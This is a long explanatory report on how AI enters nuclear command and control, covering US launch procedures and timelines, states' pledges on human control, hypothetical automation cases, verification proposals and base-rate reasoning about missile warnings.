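# Human judgement and accountability when AI informs nuclear decisions

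## How nuclear decisions are made and where AI enters

Nuclear-armed states operate satellites, radars, command posts and communications links around the clock so that a political leader can learn of an attack, decide how to respond and send orders to the forces. Computers have helped with this work since the 1950s. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now spreading through the warning, intelligence and planning work that informs the leader. Several of these governments have pledged that a human will always decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The value of that pledge depends largely on what information reaches that person, how it is presented and how many minutes they have to decide.

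Most of what outsiders know about the procedure comes from the United States, where officials have testified in public and retired commanders give interviews. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) gives the fullest recent account. Its main sources include General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM, the military command responsible for nuclear operations), and Greg Weaver, a former nuclear policy official on the Joint Staff.

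### From sensor to launch order

Infrared satellites detect the hot plume of a climbing ballistic missile almost at once. They send the data to ground stations, which process it and forward it to STRATCOM, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and NORAD, the joint US-Canadian organisation for aerospace warning. Five ground radars, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, can then detect an intercontinental missile in mid-flight, roughly ten minutes after launch. American procedure calls for both kinds of evidence because heat sensors and radars work on different physical principles, and whatever causes an error in one will probably not cause an error in the other. But Knight-Boyle points out that a president under time pressure might order a launch before any radar data arrives.

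Warning crews at NORAD and STRATCOM tell their commanders what they see and how confident they are that it is an attack. If confidence is high, and especially if other intelligence supports the warning or a crisis is already under way, the warning goes to more senior officials. Kehler describes a conference call that starts at lower levels. Advisers try to confirm the warning, more senior people join, and eventually the president does. In a massive surprise attack, the officers on duty would probably skip the intermediate steps and bring the president in immediately.

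The president then hears an assessment from the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other commanders, if they can be reached. The head of STRATCOM would probably present the strike options. If the president wants to discuss using nuclear weapons, the call becomes a formal "nuclear decision conference", which the Pentagon command centre runs.

The options are prepared long before the president has to choose one. Each president sets or inherits written guidance on what nuclear forces should achieve if deterrence fails. The defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff turn that guidance into more detailed instructions, planners choose targets and match weapons to them, and lawyers check the results against the law of armed conflict. The resulting short list of options goes into the "black book", kept in the briefcase that a military aide carries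 near the president. Jimmy Carter complained that an earlier version was too dense for a quick decision, and officials simplified it so much that a former aide to Bill Clinton compared it to a Denny's breakfast menu. The president may also choose to do nothing, or ask STRATCOM for a new option, a process planners call adaptive planning. Planners can put together a strike with a few weapons fairly quickly, but a crisis would not leave time to design one with hundreds.

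To give the order, the president reads out an identification code from a card known as the "biscuit". The command centre converts the order into a message of about 150 characters containing the chosen plan, the launch time and the separate codes that unlock the missiles. Launch crews check the message's authentication codes against those in their own safes. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles. Only two crews need to turn their keys, so the missiles would launch even if the other six officers refused. Nobody can recall the missiles after launch.

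Launch crews in bunkers have almost no idea why an order came, so they cannot judge whether it makes sense or even whether it is lawful. Judgement is concentrated higher up, in the president, a handful of advisers and senior officers, and the people and now software that prepare the information these leaders see.

### How long the president has

Launch on warning means ordering a retaliatory launch after sensors detect an attack but before its warheads arrive. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, estimates that missiles launched from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and those fired from submarines near the American coast perhaps half that. Because mechanical and administrative steps take up some of this time, some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the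 options and choose.

In the 15-minute submarine case, by Knight-Boyle's figures, the command centre could send the order in about a minute and the land-based missiles could fire as little as two minutes after receiving it. That leaves about 12 minutes for detection, the warning crews' assessment, finding the president, the briefing, the identity check and the president's deliberation. The 30-minute case allows more time, but a third of the flight has passed before the radars can add anything to what the satellites detected. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs of having six minutes to decide how to respond to "a blip on a radar scope".

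The hurry comes mainly from the land-based missiles, which sit in silos whose locations an adversary knows, and from the command system itself, which an attack might cripple. Submarines at sea would probably survive, and bombers can take off early and turn back. So a president can wait. What the United States would actually do is deliberately unclear. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, lists three possibilities: launching once the warning is unambiguous, launching after the first detonations, and riding out the whole attack before replying. (He reserves the phrase "launch under attack" for the middle one. Other writers, including the congressional analysts, use it for what is here called launch on warning.)

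People disagree about how dangerous the prompt launch option is. Former defense secretary William Perry and Tom Collina argue that American policy pushes a president towards launching, since the alternative is to lose the silo-based missiles. Critics also point to Cold War false alarms. Defenders answer that the president can always delay, that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence, and that no president would read ambiguous data as an all-out attack. The last argument seems to me the weakest, because it assumes that ambiguous data will still look ambiguous when it reaches the president.

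*(Correction: the last sentence above should begin "The last of these answers is the weakest".)*

Many crises would unfold more slowly than a ten-minute emergency. Kehler thinks a president would most likely consider nuclear use during a confrontation or regional war with a nuclear-armed adversary, perhaps one that had escalated further than anyone expected. Leaders might then have days or weeks, which gives them more time to check a doubtful claim but also far more material to consider, such as intelligence assessments, forecasts of the adversary's next move and revised plans. AI can influence all of this material, whereas in a ten-minute emergency it enters mainly through the sensor data.

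### Who may decide

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, a power known as sole authority. The National Security Council put this in writing in 1948. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president needs nobody's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the same analysts expect legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. Hays at one point describes the defense secretary as sharing the authority, which conflicts with his own introduction and with the Defense Department's 2024 statement that the president alone holds it.

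A person with sole authority to use nuclear weapons may not be the only one who shapes the decision, as the atomic bombings of Japan show. Harry Truman learned the details of the bomb in April 1945, partly from a memorandum by General Leslie Groves, who ran the project. Groves assumed that the United States would use the bomb and that the target would be Japan. He also drafted the strike directive that July, which the secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved. Knight-Boyle suspects that this experience led Truman to take control of nuclear use for the presidency in August. Truman could have stopped the bombings, as she says, but other people had framed the choice before he saw it.

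Other states make these decisions differently. The British prime minister writes "letters of last resort" telling the captains of the Trident submarines what to do if they lose all communication, and so makes part of the decision in advance, without any warning data. In India, a Political Council led by the prime minister has the power to authorise nuclear use, and a second council, led by the national security adviser, advises it and carries out its orders.

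### The five functions of command and control

Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the exercise of authority over nuclear forces, from monitoring threats to deciding and giving orders. Writers often confuse it with nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which is the equipment, facilities, procedures and people through which that authority works. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) calls NC2 the ways and NC3 the means. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, notes that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems and that many ordinary military networks feed into them. American doctrine divides NC2 into five functions, and AI has a different role in each.

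Force management covers assigning, training, deploying and maintaining the forces. The US Air Force wants a single AI interface to help maintain its ageing Minuteman III missiles, whose data are spread across some 60 disconnected systems, according to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI* (2026). A mistake here could take a missile out of service or leave a fault undetected, but it would be only remotely connected to the president's decision on whether to use nuclear weapons.

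Planning means developing and revising strike plans. STRATCOM staff update the plans whenever targets change, such as when Russia builds or dismantles missile silos, and software could plausibly spot such changes and propose revisions. On the ChinaTalk podcast episode *Nukes and AI*, former White House arms control official Pranay Vaddi suggested that AI might also identify targets that matter little to the president's objective or have already been destroyed by other means. He thinks such efficiencies could eventually allow a smaller arsenal.

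Situation monitoring means collecting, assessing and passing on information about forces, possible targets and events around the world. It includes early warning and is where the case for AI is strongest. The US Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in cluttered data. Hays argues that well-designed AI could make warnings clearer, which would give more people longer to confer. He also warns that with faster processing, officials may be tempted to act before a second sensor has confirmed what the first detected. The outcome depends on whether commanders use the time saved to check the warning.

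In doctrine, decision-making means the assessment, review and consultation that precede an order. A plausible AI tool for this stage would work like a very fast wargame, simulating how an adversary might respond to each American move and suggesting options that advisers had missed.

Force direction means carrying out the decision, including any order to stop. AI could reroute messages around jamming or a cyberattack faster than human operators could, and check for signs of a forged order. But engineers built the electronic locks on American warheads partly to slow the process down and leave room for human oversight, and software tuned to remove delay could also remove the room for oversight.

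### Classifiers, forecasters and language models

"AI" in these examples refers to quite different systems. A classifier assigns a measurement to a category, such as missile plume or sunlight on cloud, usually with a confidence score. Engineers can test it against real missile tests and space launches to learn how often it errs, at least in similar conditions. It cannot determine intent from a heat plume, and warning systems cannot tell whether a missile that can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead is carrying a nuclear one.

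A forecasting model estimates something that has not happened yet, such as whether troop movements will lead to an attack. Its makers have much less to test it on than a classifier's makers do, because there have been few serious nuclear crises and no two nuclear-armed states have ever exchanged nuclear strikes. A forecast of 70 per cent may look just like a classifier's 70 per cent on a screen, even though the forecasting model's accuracy has been tested far less.

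Large language models are trained on text and can summarise, answer questions, write reports and propose options. They can also state falsehoods confidently. Shanahan judged in September 2025 that even the most advanced models were too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Models have improved since then and may be less brittle, but a more capable model is not necessarily easier to interpret. Shanahan also worries about AI agents, which take actions across computer networks with little supervision.

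A single briefing could depend on three kinds of AI system. A classifier flags activity at a missile base, a forecasting model assigns a probability, and a language model writes the paragraph that an adviser reads. Unless someone keeps the output of each step separate, the adviser cannot tell a well-tested measurement from a guess.

### How far integration had gone by late 2026

Published accounts of current AI use in NC3 seem to contradict each other. In September 2025, Shanahan saw "no evidence" that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures, although he thought AI would almost certainly enter neighbouring systems. But *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, an undated Federation of American Scientists policy memo, states that "simpler forms of AI" already work in early-warning sensors,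 which are part of NC3.

The two statements contradict each other if taken literally, but they most likely use "AI" to mean different things. The memo names no particular system. It may well be referring to the existing early-warning systems that *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes as using "semi-automated technologies". Hays recounts that American warning satellites were recognising missile plumes automatically by the 1970s. If that counts as AI, then AI has been in NC3 for half a century. Shanahan evidently has newer systems in mind.

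His remark about intentions is harder to reconcile with the record. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, told the Senate that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", and spoke of opportunities to adopt it into the nuclear systems architecture. Hays takes this testimony as a sign of growing momentum towards AI in NC3, while Shanahan quotes from it as reassurance that humans will stay in charge. It is probably safest to say, as Hays does, that as of January 2026 the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3.

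The two accounts from later in 2026 are easier to reconcile. In June, Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to intelligence analysis, conventional planning and office work, though some nuclear work continued, for example on NC3 cybersecurity. In September, Isabelle Williams wrote in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that integration was under way. Scharre and Depp are describing priorities, and low-priority work can still progress. Williams also covers a wider area, including intelligence, cyber operations, targeting and the general information environment, and many of her examples come from conventional wars.

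Public evidence indicates that the United States uses automated classification in its warning sensors, some newer AI to defend NC3 networks, and much more AI in the surrounding intelligence and planning work. It does not show AI in the formal procedure by which a president decides. The evidence supports very few conclusions about the other eight nuclear-armed states. Vaddi calls the way each military is integrating AI a well-kept secret. Given this secrecy, a lack of evidence about intentions is weak grounds for confidence.

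New sensors may affect nuclear decisions sooner than any formal decision about AI does. The present infrared warning satellites have passed a strict certification for nuclear use, under secret rules. The Pentagon is now adding larger numbers of satellites in several orbits, and Hays warns that such networks may contribute to NC3 without that certification. AI is well suited to combining their uneven data. Hays writes that a signal from the certified satellites might be enough on its own to wake the president, but nobody has settled how much weight to give the lower-quality data.

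## What a promise of human control covers

A government that promises human control of nuclear weapons may mean only that a person will give the order to launch, or it may mean that people will also control the warning, intelligence and planning work that comes before the order. Public pledges differ on this, and no state has fully explained which steps it means, as Su, Wan and colleagues found in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

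### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, a system cannot act until a person authorises the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the process runs from start to finish without human involvement. These terms come from the debate about conventional weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* uses the US Defense Department's 2012 definition, which concerns an operator who selects targets and authorises attacks on them.

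The practical difference is what happens if the officer does nothing. If the officer is confused, cut off or dead, the missile stays in its silo when the officer is in the loop but launches when the officer is on the loop.

Terms such as "in the loop" do not specify which human must be involved or how much that person must know. In the American procedure, the president is in the loop, but so are launch crews who cannot judge the order. The president also counts as in the loop whether they have studied the evidence for an hour or only glanced at a single line on a screen.

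### The wording of the pledges

The Arms Control Association's factsheet, last reviewed in July 2026, gathers most of the official statements. The Russian text below is an unofficial machine translation.

| Statement | Key words | What they reach |
|---|---|---|
| US, British and French working paper, August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Warning and intelligence work, if "critical", and carrying out the order |
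| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | a human "in the loop" for the same kinds of action | The same, for decisions both to start and to end nuclear use |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision alone |
| Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Carrying out the order |
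| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | humans take "the ultimate responsibility" | Who answers for weapons, and control over "all relevant weapons systems" |
| Indian foreign secretary, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Decisions, perhaps including some short of use |
| US report to the 2026 NPT Review Conference | a human in the loop for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Information and execution, without the word "critical" |
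| Russian report to the same conference | human judgement has "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Everything nuclear, but loosely |
| French report to the same conference | refers back to the 2022 working paper | As in 2022 |

(The NPT is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members normally review it every five years.)

Britain had also promised in June 2022 to maintain "human political control" of its weapons at all times, whatever AI it used in its strategic systems. Pakistan supports "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons and has urged the other nuclear states to endorse it. The factsheet lists no pledge from Israel or North Korea.

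The word "informing" makes the 2022 working paper broader than the Biden-Xi statement. A radar crew's assessment, an intelligence estimate and the summary in a briefing all inform the president's decision, so the paper covers at least some of the work where AI is most likely to appear. The Biden-Xi statement covers none of that work. A classifier could raise the alarm and a language model could write it up with nobody checking either, and both leaders would have kept their word as long as a person then decided. Messmer overlooks this limit when she writes in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025), a Chatham House article, that the two presidents agreed "to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions". They made the much narrower promise to keep a human in charge of those decisions.

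How far "informing" extends depends on which actions count as "critical", and Su and colleagues note that governments have not listed them. On any ordinary reading, detecting a missile plume must be one of them, yet American satellites have recognised plumes automatically for decades. If the pledge required a person to approve every such detection, the United States would have been in breach from the day it was made. The drafters presumably meant something looser, such as that people design the system, watch it and can overrule it. That standard is sensible, but it is hard to say what would breach it.

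The May 2026 US report drops the phrase "all actions critical to" from the promise and keeps the rest. Read literally, the new sentence could extend the promise to all information that reaches the president, or narrow it to require only one human somewhere in the process. The Arms Control Association treats it as a reaffirmation of the old policy, and the change may be only editorial.

In Section 1638, Congress addressed the opposite end of the process, declaring it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of positive human action in executing the president's decisions. The policy covers the steps from the president's decision to the missile launch, but not those from the sensors to the president. It is also weaker than a prohibition. In 2023, members of Congress had introduced a bill to forbid federal spending on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system.

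The Chinese and Russian formulas are less clear. China's white paper gives the purpose of human control as preventing "unauthorized actions", so it might allow an AI tool that commanders had authorised. Russia's "decisive role" for human judgement allows other things to play lesser roles. The Russian position could also change. General Sergei Karakaev, who commands Russia's land-based missile forces, said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical" because the technology had not been fully studied. That objection could weaken as the technology improves.

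### Newer statements

The 2026 review conference ended in May without an agreed outcome. The latest understanding between Washington and Beijing came six months later, after Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. On 20 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him more fully: "Humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for advanced AI. Bessent added that such systems should not be autonomous for "major military actions".

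This is broader than the 2024 statement because it covers conventional war, but it is also weaker in some ways, since "involved" is a lesser requirement than "control". In Bessent's sentence, the machine even makes the decision while the human takes part. He was speaking on television, so his phrasing may not match what the leaders agreed. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Launching nuclear weapons would clearly count as a major military action, but it is unclear whether an AI-written warning assessment is a "military decision".

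The most demanding text comes mostly from states without nuclear weapons. In resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The resolution passed on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

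The United States, Britain and France had promised human control over "informing and executing", but they voted against a resolution demanding human control. According to *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026), they objected that the text ignored AI's possible benefits for NC3, while Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first. Mennesson and Harjani suspect that these states also wanted to avoid creating expectations about their conduct, even through a resolution with no legal force. That seems likely, because a government can reinterpret its own pledge more easily than one that other states have written for it.

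On 4 December 2026 the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, according to an Associated Press report published by 95.5 WSB, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting.

### A leader who approves an AI warning within minutes

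Suppose an AI system reports an incoming attack with high confidence, but no second sensor has confirmed it. The president sees the assessment, asks one question and orders a launch four minutes later.

The Biden-Xi statement permits this because a human made the decision, and section 1638 permits it because humans carried out the order. India's wording permits it too. Under the 2022 working paper, the answer depends on what happened before the president joined the call. The United States could fairly claim human involvement in informing the decision if a warning crew examined the assessment and could have rejected it, but not if the software's output went straight to the president. The paper doesn't make clear whether the claim would hold in the most likely situation, in which a crew looked at the output for thirty seconds and had nothing to compare it with.

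Something like this has reportedly happened in conventional war. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, discuss press investigations into Lavender, an AI system that Israeli forces allegedly used to identify people to bomb in Gaza. One anonymous source described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. Although a human was in the loop every time, Amoroso and colleagues call this kind of arrangement a "procedural façade" of control.

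Supporters of AI in early warning argue that faster processing would give the president more time to think. Amoroso and colleagues reply that somebody has to check the output, which may take as long as the machine saved. Even a system with high average accuracy needs this check, because any particular alarm could be one of its rare mistakes. Such systems can also fail on inputs that would not fool a person, and their reasoning is often opaque, which makes checking slower. Suppose AI cuts the warning crews' assessment from three minutes to one. If an officer then needs four minutes to test the result against other evidence, the president loses two minutes. If the test takes one minute, he gains one.

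The argument shows that the time gain is uncertain, and does not show that it is impossible. Designers could measure it in exercises.

### A retaliation system that runs under a supervisor

A hypothetical system launches a counterstrike by itself when its sensors detect nuclear explosions and its links to the capital go dead. An officer watches it and can press a button to stop it.

The Soviet Union built something close to this with Perimeter, a system that entered service in 1985 and was meant to guarantee retaliation even if a first strike killed the leadership. The fullest popular account is David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009), which draws on Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on the system. In Hoffman's account, the leadership would give permission in advance, during a crisis. The system then checked for signs of nuclear detonations on Soviet territory and for a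 loss of contact with the General Staff. If it found both, a small crew in a deep bunker could launch command rockets, which would fly across the country broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners had considered a version without the crew and rejected it.

If Hoffman and Yarynich are right, Perimeter had humans in the loop, though those humans would have had very little information to act on. The system's nickname, "Dead Hand", has encouraged the belief that it was fully automatic. Karakaev said in 2011 that it was still in operation. Outsiders do not know what Russia has changed in it since, or whether it now contains any AI.

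The imagined system has no such crew, only a supervisor on the loop. A government that operated it could still claim to have kept its promise, because the leader took "the decision to use nuclear weapons" when he switched the system on. British practice gives this claim some support, since the prime minister also decides in advance, in the letters of last resort. But a British submarine captain must still open the letter, judge that the conditions hold and act. The phrase "human control" does not settle whether the promise was broken, since Su and colleagues warn that some states may treat a human on the loop as sufficient control.

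Section 1638's phrase "positive human action" excludes a system that proceeds unless a supervisor presses a stop button, because failing to press the button is not a positive action. The American promise of a human "in the loop" also excludes such a system, as does the UN resolution's language on autonomous initiation. Narrow wording about execution can therefore rule out a system that a broader promise of human control would allow.

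### A leader who chooses from options that AI selected

In this case the president has an hour. He hears a full briefing, questions his advisers and picks the second of three strike options. Software generated several hundred options and discarded all but these three.

He decided freely, which satisfies every pledge about the decision itself, but he could not choose a plan he never saw. The "informing" pledges cover this case if drawing up a list counts as informing, which it probably does. It is harder to say what human involvement would be enough.

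Human staffs have always narrowed the options, as General Groves did for Truman. A president can ask an adviser why an option is missing, and the adviser may remember why it was rejected. Software can provide something similar if it keeps the rejected options and a person reviews them. Reviewers can spend months on plans that go into the black book, and American rules already require the defense secretary to approve nuclear plans. In a crisis, adaptive planning may leave time to review only the three remaining options.

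The case is plausible. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), the group's director, Daryl Kimball, quotes STRATCOM's commander as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission. The commander was talking about analysing large streams of data and did not mention choosing strike options. However, Kimball notes that some advocates want AI to help commanders, including the president, choose those options.

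### Conditions for meaningful control

Meaningful human control means that a person has the time, information, understanding and power to decide otherwise. The phrase spread through the debate on autonomous weapons after the British campaign group Article 36 used it in 2013 to distinguish real control from a perfunctory click. There is no agreed definition, but proposed definitions overlap a good deal. A 2024 UN report on governments' views lists sufficient information about the weapon and its surroundings, and the ability to exercise judgement, limit what the system does, change its objectives and shut it down.

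Amoroso and colleagues extend the idea of human control to decision-support systems, which use no force but can distort what people believe. They want the decision-maker to be able to assess whether the system's picture of the world is correct, form a considered view of its advice, foresee the effects of acting on that advice, and filter it.

In a nuclear warning, the four conditions would look roughly like this:

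- Time means enough minutes to question the assessment and hear the answer, after subtracting those needed to transmit the order.
- Information means access to the evidence behind the AI's conclusion, together with any evidence against it.
- Understanding means knowing what the system can and cannot detect, and how it tends to fail. The president need not follow the mathematics, but somebody on the call should be able to explain what a confidence of 90 per cent is based on.
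- Power to refuse means that the leader can say no, or not yet, without the system or the procedure going ahead anyway.

The conditions conflict. More evidence takes longer to absorb, and the power to refuse means less if waiting has severe consequences, such as the loss of the silo-based missiles. Nobody has set a minimum number of minutes for the decision.

Many arrangements without AI also fail this standard. A president with six minutes to interpret a radar blip lacked meaningful control in the 1980s, when the analysts were all human. This breadth counts in favour of the standard. If the conditions fail because of launch on warning, removing AI will not restore them, and a government that keeps that posture may be unable to deliver the meaningful control it promises. AI matters to the extent that it improves or worsens the four conditions, including by encouraging people to defer to it.

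Some non-nuclear governments dislike the whole approach for a different reason. Their officials have argued in private meetings that praising human control may make a human decision to use nuclear weapons look legitimate. According to Su and colleagues, this worry led the United States to drop a sentence on nuclear weapons from its 2023 political declaration on military AI while seeking other countries' support.

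### Russia's objection

Russia accepts human control as "an important constraint" on weapons that use AI, and regards the human decision-maker as responsible for the use of force. It rejects using the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements, arguing in a December 2024 comment to the UN that the term has no clear definition in international law. It made the same objection to "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and to requirements such as traceability and explainability.

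The complaint has some force, because if nobody can say how much control is meaningful, every government can certify its own compliance. Russia is also less isolated than the dispute over the phrase suggests. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment" for conventional weapons, and Britain says the right degree of human involvement depends on the weapon and the setting, but neither formula is any more precise.

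Supporters can answer that negotiators can define the terms as they negotiate, starting from the UN list and the conditions of Amoroso and colleagues. The law of war also relies on standards that have no numerical threshold. It forbids attacks that would cause "excessive" civilian harm compared with the expected military advantage, and commanders and courts apply that rule case by case. The analogy is imperfect, because courts can examine a bombing afterwards, but few people would be able to review a nuclear exchange.

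A simpler answer is that the objection would also rule out Russia's own pledge, since neither "decisive role" nor "human control" has a settled legal meaning. Rejecting phrases for vagueness would disqualify nearly every entry in the table above. States should instead attach conditions to whichever phrase they choose.

It is doubtful that they will. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) reports that most supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want to ban those that inherently operate without meaningful human control. Only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against that year's resolution on autonomous weapons. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that talks in November 2026 produced a text that left open whether any future rules would bind states, after opposition from the United States and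 Russia.

### Whether anyone could verify a pledge

Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but the images don't show whether a warning officer questioned an AI assessment or simply passed it on. Checking that would require access to software, staff procedures and training records inside some of a state's most secret systems, and engineers can change software the day after an inspection. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, conclude that there is no simple way to verify commitments to human control. A promise about how AI informs decisions is harder to check than one about execution because it covers far more people and machines. An adversary therefore has less reason to believe it, even though it would offer more protection.

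Saltini and Pan want states to limit the probability of an accident, as regulators of civil nuclear reactors do, instead of relying on the presence of a human. They suggest a ceiling such as one accidental launch in 10 million years of operation. Analysts would draw an event tree, a diagram that starts with a fault and shows the probability that each safeguard fails to catch it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI system produces a false report of an attack once in ten years, and that automatic cross-checks miss one such report in 1,000. The annual probability that a false report reaches human officials is then 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 10,000. If we assume, pessimistically, that any report the officials fail to reject leads to a launch, they must miss no more than one false report in 1,000 to stay under the ceiling. If haste makes them miss one in ten, the annual risk is one in 100,000,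 which is 100 times the ceiling, even though a human is still in the loop.

The exercise shows why a person's presence is a poor measure of safety, but it does not solve the problem of verification. Another government would have to trust probabilities that depend on the same secret designs, and Saltini and Pan concede that the risk may be impossible to quantify with confidence. Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the safeguards fail independently, but officials who look at the same faulty data as the automatic checks may well make the same mistake.

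Partial checks are still possible. States could publish their procedures, as the General Assembly has asked, and describe which actions they regard as critical. Much military AI has commercial origins, so Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that an agreement could refer to testing standards that are already partly public. Although a rival could not watch the officer at the console, it could read those standards and ask whether a state's suppliers meet them.

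## How much weight a warning deserves

A president may have the time, information, understanding and power to reject a warning and still not know how far to believe it. Calibrated reliance means following a system's output as much as its accuracy in the case at hand justifies. Overall accuracy can mislead, because a system that gives the right answer 99.9 per cent of the time can still be wrong in nearly all of its alarms.

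### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard method for combining new evidence with what one already knew. In words: start with how likely an attack was before the alarm, then adjust for how much more often the alarm sounds during attacks than in quiet periods. The starting figure is the base rate, and the size of the adjustment is the likelihood ratio. The arithmetic is simplest in odds, where odds of 1 to 4 mean a probability of one in five:

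odds of attack after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio

A hypothetical satellite system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of quiet periods. An alarm is therefore 990 times as likely in an attack as in a quiet period, a figure called the likelihood ratio. If the base rate is one attack in 100,000 periods, the odds of an attack before the alarm are 1 to 99,999. Multiplying by 990 gives odds of about 1 to 101 after the alarm, or roughly a 1 per cent probability of an attack.

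Suppose that ten million periods contain 100 attacks, and that a warning system detects 99 of them but raises about 10,000 false alarms in the remaining periods. Only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. If each period lasts a day, there would be an attack about every 270 years and a false alarm about every three years, which most engineers would consider good performance.

The usual mistake is to ignore the base rate and treat the machine's accuracy as the chance that its alarm is true. *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (2012) uses almost the same numbers in an example about astronomers looking for alien signals. A detector with a 0.1 per cent failure rate sorts a million signals, 10 of them artificial. Someone who ignores the base rate will be 99.9 per cent certain that a detection is artificial, although the detector would also flag about 1,000 natural signals.

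People can make the same mistake with an AI classifier's confidence score, because engineers often train classifiers on data in which the rare event is far more common than in real life. If half the training examples were attacks, a score of 99.9 per cent would be correct if attacks also occurred in half of all real periods. With a base rate of one in 100,000, the same evidence supports a probability of about 1 per cent.

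### A second sensor

If a radar network of the same quality also raises the alarm, and its errors are independent of the satellites' errors, the odds of an attack rise by another factor of 990 and the probability reaches about 91 per cent.

Now suppose that a false radar alarm accompanies half of the satellites' false alarms, perhaps because both sets of data pass through the same faulty computer. A radar alarm is only about twice as likely in a real attack (99 per cent) as after a false satellite alarm (50 per cent). It therefore roughly doubles the odds of an attack, raising the probability from 1 per cent to 2 per cent.

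These two radar networks could have identical test records, so testing the radars alone would not reveal which kind a country had bought. Engineers would have to test the radars and satellites together and look for shared failures, which are hard to count because they should be rare.

| Chance of attack before any alarm | Satellite alarm alone | With an independent radar alarm | With a radar alarm that repeats half the satellites' false alarms | Satellite alarm, but independent radars detect nothing |
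|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 91% | 2% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 99.9% | 66% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99.99% | 95% | 9% |

The last column applies only once any missiles would be within the radars' view. Before then, the radars would detect nothing whether or not an attack was under way.

Better software can reduce false alarms. Agahi describes a 2024 project by the defence company Northrop Grumman to develop machine learning that filters out false missile tracks by their speed, shape and altitude. If such software cut the invented system's false alarms tenfold, a single alarm in calm times would mean a 9 per cent chance of attack instead of 1 per cent. This would help, but about ten alarms in eleven would still be false, and an independent radar network would help much more.

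American officials call their practice of checking satellite warnings against radar "dual phenomenology". According to the Nautilus Institute, a STRATCOM instruction uses it to set the threat level after satellites detect a possible missile. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, Depp and Scharre (2024) ask whether the United States should adopt a similar "dual algorithm" practice for AI. The two systems would use different methods and training data, though separately built models can still share causes of error.

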